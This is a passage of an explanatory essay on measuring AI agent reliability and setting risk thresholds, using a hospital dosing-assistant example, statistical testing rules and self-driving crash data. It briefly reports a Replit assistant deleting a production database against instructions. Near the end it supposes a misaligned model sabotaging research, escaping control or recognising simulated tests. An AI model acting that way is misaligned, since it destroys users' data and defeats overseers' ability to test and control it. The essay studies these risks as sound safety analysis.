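Calibration compares what an agent says about its chances with how often it succeeds. Testers sort the N tasks into groups with similar stated confidence. If group k contains nₖ tasks, with average confidence cₖ and success rate yₖ, then

calibration = 1 − Σ (nₖ/N) × |yₖ − cₖ|

An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time is well calibrated. But even a perfectly calibrated agent may not help users decide which answers to check. If an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence on every task, its confidence scores don't help users identify the 20 failures.

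Discrimination measures that ability. Testers pair every success with every failure and count the pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success:

discrimination = pairs with higher confidence in the success / all pairs

In the usual version of this measure, a tie counts as half a pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the measures for three imaginary agents that each complete 80 of 100 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from 1, so a higher score is better in every column.

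| What the agent says | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "100 per cent" on every task | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "80 per cent" on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| "60 per cent" on its successes and "50 per cent" on its failures | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The last agent is badly calibrated but would be the most useful to a hospital, which could catch every mistake by having a pharmacist check everything below 55 per cent confidence. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score for their combined predictability score because, they argue, it rewards both calibration and discrimination. Here it ranks the more useful agent second, so a buyer should look at discrimination separately.

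This part of the test also measures something narrower than Taddeo and colleagues' definition. The testers ask for the agent's confidence after it has finished the task, when it can look back over everything it did. That can help a person decide whether to trust an answer, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because users of commercial models usually can't see the internal probabilities, but users can also ask for the agent's confidence before it starts, or train a separate predictor.

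### Why average harm can hide a catastrophe

The safety score is 1 minus the same product that Pan and colleagues use for risk:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. Like that risk figure, the score doesn't distinguish frequent minor harm from rare grave harm. A system scores 0.99 whether it commits low-severity violations in 4 per cent of tasks or high-severity ones in 1 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

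The severity figures depend on GPT-4o, a language model that reads the agent's record and scores each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions label scores from 6 to 8 "high" and put the exposure of personal data in that range, but the calculation treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. The finding that most violations were of low or moderate severity therefore results partly from this scale.

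### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that may require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used 26 of its airline tasks and left out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In other runs, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

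Overall reliability improved slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Some of the slow progress in consistency may come from the way it is measured. A weak model that fails nearly every task gets a high consistency score, while a more useful model that succeeds on half of them at random scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing. An agent that is 99 per cent accurate can't score below 0.96. They agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but point out that today's agents are far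 from perfect, and that two equally accurate agents can still differ in consistency as much as A and B do.

The temperature settings also complicate comparisons over time. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer that setting, so they ran on their makers' default settings. Some of their extra variation could come from those defaults rather than from weakness at the task.

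Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model's confidence estimates can therefore match its overall success rate more closely without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

The τ-bench result looks less encouraging in the detailed plots. All the models were severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed modest improvement. For most models, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, most models could identify their weaker answers at least modestly well. The improvement on τ-bench therefore began from a very low starting point,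 and with 26 tasks it was measured on few failures.

Errors in a benchmark can also make a model look less predictable than it is. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct counts as overconfident. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved calibration scores for almost every agent.

Many models still had trouble with reworded instructions, more so on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench, an agent that misreads a customer's request has only a few tools to misuse, while in GAIA an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search. Nearly all the models handled tool failures well, but the test was mild. It introduced a fault into 20 per cent of calls, and in the published procedure the software retries a call up to three times before reporting an error, so only about 2 per cent of calls finally fail. The high scores for robustness to faults are therefore weak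 evidence of how an agent would cope if its search tool were down for hours.

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect refund or charge.

Rabanser and colleagues claim that tests like theirs could have revealed, before release, the weaknesses behind several well-known failures. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Repeated tests with reworded instructions might have shown that the prohibition didn't always hold. But the right test is easier to pick after an accident, and a tester would have needed to include a database that the agent could delete. The measures describe how an agent behaves on the chosen tasks, and neither benchmark includes many unfamiliar situations.

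The study used one harness per benchmark, so another harness could change the results. The researchers acknowledge that most of their choices about which measures to include and how to weight them are also open to debate. An early preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so readers should take those figures from the later version. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May. The results may not apply to later models, particularly on calibration, which was changing quickly.

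## How much unpredictability is acceptable, and on what grounds?

A hospital that knows its AI assistant's Brier score still has to decide whether the assistant is predictable enough to use. Many demands for predictability are too vague to help with that decision. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) defines a predictable system as one that "acts how we think it should do in a given situation". Its example is a coffee machine that works eight times in ten and leaves its owner wondering about the other two. The owner can't use this definition to determine whether two failures in ten are too many, or whose expectations count.

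### What a threshold must state

If a contract required a hospital's dosing assistant to be "sufficiently predictable", nobody could test whether the vendor had complied. The table replaces the phrase with a usable threshold, using invented figures.

| What to state | For the dosing assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | A patient receives more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, with no warning from the assistant |
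| Severity | Liver damage that may need treatment |
| Probability | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Exposure | Per dose given |
| People at risk | Adult inpatients |
| Operating conditions | The current version, on general wards, with the hospital's records connected |
| Required confidence | 95 per cent that the true rate is within the limit |

The words "with no warning" make this a limit on unpredictability, because an overdose that the assistant flags in time doesn't count. The word "receives" makes the ward the unit of evaluation. If the contract's wording were "the assistant recommends", the limit would also count overdoses that the nurses catch.

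The amount of exposure matters as much as the probability of harm. An overdose rate of one in 10,000 doses affects about one in 1,000 patients if each patient gets ten doses, and causes ten overdoses a year if the hospital gives 100,000 doses a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that aviation sets limits per flight hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. A limit for a shorter period has to be stricter to keep the total risk the same.

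The same applies to a limit that covers fewer kinds of accident. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined, close to the old total of 90.

If a harm already happens without AI, the threshold should usually limit how much the AI adds to it. Koessler and colleagues want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is harder. If each company counts its rivals' expected systems as part of the existing risk, each can use the others' expected recklessness to justify its own.

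The required confidence matters because harm can be real but too small to observe. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, estimates that studies of human populations reliably detect a rise in a disease only if the rise is about 10 per cent or more. So if a disease normally kills one person in ten, an extra death per 100 people could go unnoticed. Yet the most common proposals for a tolerable risk of death are between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The absence of visible harm therefore doesn't show that a system is within such a limit.

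### Five grounds, one hospital

The hospital needs a reason for setting the threshold above at 1 in 10,000. The invented case below shows how five possible reasons differ. The hospital gives 100,000 doses of paracetamol a year, 10,000 of them to patients who took some at home in the previous 24 hours. Nurses usually asked about this when they chose the doses themselves, but they rarely do now that the assistant recommends doses. The hospital could pay a pharmacist to ask every new patient.

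| Unflagged overdoses a year | Patients who took paracetamol at home | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses alone | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Assistant | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Assistant and pharmacist | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An overdose costs 5,000 euros on average in harm and treatment, and the pharmacist costs 120,000 euros a year.

A **fixed ceiling** of one overdose per 10,000 doses allows ten overdoses a year, so the assistant fails with 20. But the nurses did worse, with 50, so if the ceiling applies only to AI and the hospital responds by switching the assistant off, more patients will get overdoses.

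A ceiling is easy to check, but someone has to choose it. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Many use one in a million per year for the death of an individual, but limits for accidents that kill many people vary enormously. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability considered unacceptable is one in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and one in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

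If the standard is **no worse than a competent human**, the assistant passes, with 20 overdoses to the nurses' 50. It might fail if "competent" meant the hospital's most careful nurses rather than its average ones. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The hospital's figures partly support this, since overdoses among patients who had taken paracetamol at home rose from 5 to 18 even though the total fell. Still, the nurses' record is relevant, because they will do the job if the assistant doesn't.

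The standard of **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) comes from British safety law of 1974. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Regulators often apply the standard to risks between two fixed limits. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

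The pharmacist would prevent 16 overdoses a year, a benefit valued at 80,000 euros. She would cost one and a half times that, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the hospital should hire her. Critics complain that the standard is vague and can discourage innovation. The case illustrates the vagueness, since nobody has said whether a cost of three times the benefit would be too much.

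**Benefits greater than costs.** Suppose the assistant saves staff time worth 200,000 euros a year and costs 50,000 to run. It also prevents 30 of the nurses' 50 overdoses. If preventing each one is worth 5,000 euros, that adds 150,000, and the net benefit is 300,000. With the pharmacist, the net benefit is 260,000, so on this ground the hospital should use the assistant and not hire her. If preventing an overdose is worth more than 7,500 euros, the hospital should hire her.

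**Consent or fair treatment.** Hansson objects that this sort of calculation lets a large enough gain for some people justify any risk to others. In his example, a gas leak threatens a chemical factory. A repairman can stop it but has a 90 per cent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths must send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse, because sending the repairman could be unfair and violate his rights.

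Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks when something overrides it. He tries five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

1. A greater benefit must outweigh the risk. This allows one person to bear the risk for another's gain.
2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would ban driving, since a stranger's car trip does nothing for a pedestrian.
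3. Alternatively, several people may share the same risk if each gains from the arrangement. Drivers can then endanger one another, but people can't trade different risks, such as the pollution from two factories.
4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. This would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains only slightly from it.
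5. That system must also be equitable.

Using the assistant without the pharmacist is hard to defend under the fifth rule. Patients who took paracetamol at home face more than three times their former risk, mainly so that other patients are safer and the hospital saves money. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) recommends identifying who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Here the managers decide and their budget benefits, but they face none of the extra risk.

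The hospital could reply that anyone might take a painkiller before an emergency, so the assistant benefits everyone before they know which group they will be in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes two thought experiments in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. In John Harsanyi's version, they know the odds and would choose the lowest average risk, which favours the assistant. In John Rawls's version, they don't know the odds and would make the worst position as good as possible. They would prefer the nurses, because the worst risk is then one in 2,000 per dose instead of one in 556.

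Requiring actual consent has a different problem, which is that any resident could stop all the traffic in a town by refusing the risk. A hospital can at least ask its patients about the assistant, though some arrive unconscious, and the question takes about as long as asking which medicines they took at home.

| Ground | May the hospital use the assistant without the pharmacist? |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed ceiling of 10 overdoses | No, there are 20 |
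| No worse than a competent human | Yes, the nurses had 50 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No, the pharmacist is worth her cost under this standard |
| Benefits greater than costs | Yes, and it is 40,000 euros better off without her |
| Fair treatment | No, one group bears too much of the risk |

Using the assistant with the pharmacist is acceptable on all five grounds, so the dispute is about 40,000 euros a year. The hospital should pay it, because the saving from going without her depends on a contestable price for liver damage, and the patients who would be harmed are the ones the assistant has made less safe. The choice would be harder if no pharmacist were available, because the hospital might then meet the ALARP standard but would still exceed the ceiling and treat one group unfairly.

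### Is unpredictability worse than the harm it causes?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Whether it should depends on how much harm an unexpected failure does. Suppose one system fails in 5 per cent of cases but flags every failure, while another fails in only 1 per cent but never flags a failure. Each flagged failure does 1 unit of harm because a person has to redo the work, and each unflagged failure does c units. Over 100 cases, the first system does 5 units of harm and the second does c, so the first is better only if c is greater than 5.

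It surely does for liver damage, but may not for a misspelt menu. The flags also have to be accurate. If the first system also raises ten false alarms per 100 cases, each also counted as 1, c must exceed 15. If it fails to flag one in five of its own failures, it has as many unflagged failures as the second system, and the flagged cases are an added burden, so it is never better.

In this calculation, predictability is valuable only because a warning reduces harm. If c is exactly 5, the systems are equal, but there are three arguments for still preferring the predictable one.

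The first ground for limiting unpredictability is responsibility. We normally blame people only for harm they could have foreseen, so an unpredictable system may injure someone without anyone being to blame. Some philosophers who write about autonomous weapons reply that the people who build or deploy such a system can accept responsibility in advance for everything it does, even what they could not foresee. They would allow this gamble for weapons not meant to kill, but not for lethal ones.

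Critics doubt that institutions would enforce such a promise. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon punished nobody, even though people, not software, had chosen the target. Institutions could also be too cautious and reject useful systems because they fear blame for any surprise.

The responsibility argument is weaker when people know how often a system fails. The hospital can't foresee which patient will get an overdose, but it knows to expect about 20 a year and can answer for accepting that number. If nobody can estimate the rate, the people who release the system don't know what they are accepting responsibility for, which is a reason for caution that an expected-harm figure doesn't include.

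The second argument is about rare catastrophes. A one in 100,000 chance that 50 people die has half the expected deaths of a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose it. Many people would reasonably choose the other risk to avoid the larger disaster.

The usual defence of averages is that actual outcomes come close to them over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Hansson accepts this defence for road safety and for rare events that belong to a large enough group of similar decisions. But no number of other decisions can balance out a nuclear war. This is an argument against relying on averages even when everyone knows a catastrophe's probability. A regulator can respond by setting separate limits for different severities, as many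 already do for accidents with different numbers of deaths.

Uncertainty about the probability can make matters much worse, however. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they have misunderstood the system and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. Hansson points out that people who distrust experts' figures may be responding rationally to this possibility.

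The third argument is that many copies of a system can fail at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a faulty update to a popular security program, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same assistant, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of a day when all its doses are wrong. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a year will have such a day, and neighbouring hospitals can help. If a shared update causes the failures, there is a 1 per cent chance per year that all 100 hospitals fail on the same day. The average is still one hospital per year, but no hospital can send its patients to another.

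Every hospital could meet its own threshold in both cases. The country therefore needs a separate limit on joint failures, and the vendor should send updates to a few hospitals first. Shared software also has an advantage, since the first hospital to find an error can warn the other 99. Expected harm also covers most of this argument once the calculation includes the cost of joint failure.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

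For the most advanced general-purpose models, there are no figures like yearly overdose counts to start from. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. People care about risk, but testers can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster.

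A risk model connects the two by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm. In this example with invented figures, a company decides that releasing a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that does a billion euros of damage. It estimates that criminals will make 20 serious attempts a year and use the model in five of them. The model may then raise the chance of success by at most about

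0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02 percentage points per attempt

If safeguards would stop nine in ten of those uses, the limit rises to 0.2 points. The company must then find a test, such as breaking into a simulated network, that a model would pass only if it gave attackers about as much help as the limit without safeguards allows. Passing this test is the capability threshold, and a model that passes needs the safeguards. A model that exceeds the 0.2-point limit needs better safeguards or should stay unreleased.

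The weakest step is the link between a test and real attacks. The estimates are also uncertain, and the limit depends on them. If criminals would use the model in 50 attempts instead of five, the limit should be ten times stricter. A capability threshold therefore still relies on an uncertain risk estimate, but the company makes that estimate before it knows how its new model has scored and has a reason to argue that the risk is acceptable.

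Koessler and colleagues see other advantages in starting from risk. A company can use one scale for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. It also has to consider how likely a harm is, whereas companies setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether the harm was possible. But a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each step without seeing the rest. Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

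More recent work has focused on the gaps in this scheme. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events by conditional probabilities and let analysts update the result when new evidence arrives. This could make a calculation like the one above easier to revise, though analysts would still have to estimate each link.

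Companies have been slow to set risk tolerances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4 per cent on this measure. The developer had ruled out some risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and its capability thresholds implied a tolerance that it never stated. The evaluators wanted a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still listed setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the field's open problems.

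### Remove the hazard or limit its probability?

Systems safety engineers object to starting with a tolerable probability. An inherently safe design makes an accident impossible, so nobody has to estimate how often it will happen. In the workshop with the hydraulic press, the owner could install a gauge, train the technicians and calculate the remaining risk of an injury from pressurised oil. Or the owner could buy an electric press, which has no oil to burst out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the main reason to prefer the second approach is that as long as a hazard exists, some event that nobody thought of can set it off.

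*Unsafe at any AUC* also criticises how organisations use small probabilities. They multiply the failure rates of several components, often accepting the manufacturers' figures, and then ignore the result because it is tiny. The rates also assume proper maintenance, which organisations tend to neglect. A threshold can encourage this use of small probabilities, since arguing an estimate down to the limit may be cheaper than redesigning the product.

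With AI agents, removing a hazard is sometimes easy. An agent that only needs to read a database can have credentials that don't allow it to delete anything.

But some hazards can't be removed without losing the benefit. The ward can't treat pain with paracetamol without some possibility of an overdose, and removing the assistant would bring back the nurses' 50 errors. An electric press has dangers of its own. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and engineers' own standards provide for that decision. Khlaaf and West cite MIL-STD-882, the US military's safety standard, under which engineers should eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest. The standard also defines thresholds for acceptable risk.

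The objection is therefore best read as a demand that developers show which hazards they removed, and why they could not remove the others, before arguing that the remaining hazards are improbable enough. The ALARP standard fits this demand better than a fixed ceiling because it requires developers who meet the ceiling to still make the system safer when doing so takes little money or effort.

### Who should set the number?

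AI companies now mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept, often without stating the level. Khlaaf and West argue that this usurps a democratic decision. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to measure the risk, and that it is a sign of an autocratic society when experts also decide what is acceptable. He did recommend figures for nuclear power, with an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk people accept in ordinary life, but elected representatives and regulators had the final say.

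Khlaaf and West also accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using an arms race with China and speculative fears of extinction to justify looser standards, especially for military AI. Their accusation of bad motives is harder to prove than their point about authority, which would hold even if every company were sincere. A company earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear much of the risk, and Hansson warns about this combination of roles.

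Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but they want companies to start experimenting with them now. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) takes a similar view. It defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI, and notes that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. The paper asks developers to publish their own risk tolerance, after consulting the public, until AI has such a regulator.

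Companies know things that regulators don't about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about criminals, terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. Neither can estimate the risk well alone, so a regulator that sets the threshold will still depend on companies for evidence and will need enough expertise to check it. Workshops can bring some of this knowledge together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. But the organisers chose the participants, who had no authority to accept a risk on anyone else's behalf.

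A public limit would be better than a private one because people who think it too loose could vote, lobby or sue to change it. It would not necessarily be stricter or more consistent, as the gap between the British and Swiss limits shows. National regulators also answer only to their own citizens, while a model released in one country can help someone attack a power grid in another. If companies set limits in the meantime, they should publish the number, their grounds for it and who would bear the risk.

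## How can a developer show that a threshold has been met?

The limit for the hospital's dosing assistant was one unflagged overdose per 10,000 doses, with 95 per cent confidence. The most direct evidence that the assistant stays within this limit is a long run of doses without an unflagged overdose. The hospital can work out how long the run must be with a short calculation.

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the true probability of failure per task. If tasks are independent, the probability that n tasks in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible. By convention, this is the value at which such a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

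(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To support a limit of one in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean doses, which takes less than four months at 100,000 doses a year. The 95 per cent confidence level means that an assistant exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It is not the probability that this assistant is within the limit, which also depends on what people knew about the assistant before the test.

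If failures occur, the tester needs a longer run.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Doses needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 4 | 9.15/n | 91,500 |

The tester has to choose the length of the run in advance, because a vendor who discards every failed run and starts again will eventually pass. If the assistant is exactly at the limit, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one clean run.

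A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. With the pharmacist, the hospital expected four unflagged overdoses per 100,000 doses, well within the limit, but this arrangement would have only a 30 per cent chance of completing 30,000 doses without one. A two-year test of 200,000 doses could allow up to 12 unflagged overdoses, and the same arrangement would pass it 94 per cent of the time. To be likely to pass, a developer therefore needs either a system far better than the limit or a much longer test.

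### What the rule assumes

The trials must be independent. If a tester runs 300 patient cases 100 times each, and the assistant's failures depend mostly on the case, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 would. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about one in 100. Failures in use also tend to cluster, and Pan and colleagues recommend widening the statistical margins when they do.

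Test conditions must resemble real use. A test that left out patients who had taken paracetamol at home would miss 18 of the assistant's 20 yearly overdoses.

The system must also stay the same, which is hard to arrange for software that changes every few weeks.

The upper limit is also valid only if the tester notices every failure. If the tester detects only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(d × n). A ward that notices one overdose in ten needs 300,000 doses with no detected overdose, instead of 30,000, to establish the same limit.

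### Limits that testing cannot reach

The rule requires about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that a system meets the aviation limit of one such failure in a billion hours. Running continuously, one machine would take about 342,000 years to log those hours, and 1,000 machines would take about 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way to avoid this much testing and found none. Fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improving failure rate still took far too much testing. Running several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem.

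Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but they also asked what other evidence could add. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and let b stand for everything people knew beforehand, expressed as an equivalent number of clean hours. For one convenient way of describing prior belief, the probability of no failure in the next s hours is

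(b + t) / (b + t + s)

If b is zero, a system that has run for 10,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, b would have to be almost a billion. The assessor would therefore need to be nearly convinced before the test began, and 10,000 hours of testing would hardly matter. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development methods or experience with similar products could justify so strong a belief.

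Prior evidence helps more when it concerns whether the software is perfect. Suppose reviews and proofs justify 90 per cent confidence that the hospital's few lines of monitoring code are perfect, and the code then passes n test cases. The chance of any failure in the next n similar cases is then at most about 2.6 per cent, whatever the failure rate would be if the code were imperfect. This is because imperfect code that fails often would probably have failed during the test, and code that fails rarely will probably get through the next n cases too. Developers of language models can't use this argument, because their models already fail in use.

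### Driving 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are the best case for testing by experience, because they do one job over and over and people have counted human crashes for decades. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the 3/n rule to them in *Driving to Safety*. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would need

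3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles if it was similar to the human rate.

By the end of June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had almost reached the smaller figure. It reports 271 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Compared with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities, it reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the company's figure for crashes with any injury, 841 fewer, and notes that the difference was larger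 for pedestrians and cyclists.

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a peer-reviewed study of over 56 million miles that found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* gives the company's own figure of 92 per cent fewer at 170 million miles.

The most useful check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

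| Comparison | Miles | Outcome | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Airbag deployed | 82% | 78–86% |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes | 68% | 60–76% |

The intervals are rough calculations from the published figures. If a 95 per cent reduction means 55 fewer crashes, there were about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and crashes as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

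Chance probably doesn't explain gaps this wide. The disputes are mostly about how the comparison is made. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not motorways, so a comparison with the national average for all roads would mix different kinds of driving.

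An overall figure can also hide worse results in one place. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the IIHS result. In Atlanta, the fleet had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. But CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over those miles. Such a driver would have a 30 per cent chance of having none, so even a record with no serious or fatal crashes there would be weak evidence of how well the fleet avoids them.

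### Have the cars settled the question of deaths?

Waymo's 271 million miles do not show that its fatality rate is below the human average. At Kalra and Paddock's human rate, that distance would result in about three deaths. If Waymo had no deaths, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly equal to the human average. One death raises the limit to about 1.75. The published comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and on that basis Waymo's record includes at least one death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

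The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same things cause both. It does not show how large the fall in deaths would be, because most cases counted as "serious injury or worse" are injuries that people survive.

An answer may not be far off, though. With only one death, a fleet would need about 435 million miles to show that it was no worse than the 1.09 benchmark. The 8.8 billion miles are for measuring the rate accurately, which a regulator may not need before allowing the cars on the road. (Whether beating an average driver is good enough is a moral and legal matter, not a statistical one.)

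Another strength of the crash record is that it covers the whole service. Each mile on a public road tests the software, the sensors, the company's staff and the behaviour of other drivers together, so nobody has to calculate the service's risk from its parts.

### When the feared event has never happened

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have no such record for the harms they fear most. For example, a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging research or escaping their control. This has not happened, but it is hard to say how many clean trials that represents. Billions of ordinary conversations gave the model no chance to do either, and a simulated chance may not count if the model recognises the simulation.

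Developers therefore argue from indirect evidence and set out the argument in a safety case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, uses the broader term "assurance case". The main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

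For the dosing assistant, the argument might run as follows:

1. Unflagged overdoses will occur in at most one in 10,000 doses on adult general wards.
2. This holds because the software blocks any dose over the daily limit, and because nurses give only doses that the software has approved.
3. The software blocks them because its record of past doses is complete and its arithmetic is correct.
4. The evidence is an audit of the records, a proof of the code, observation of the nurses and a trial of 30,000 doses.

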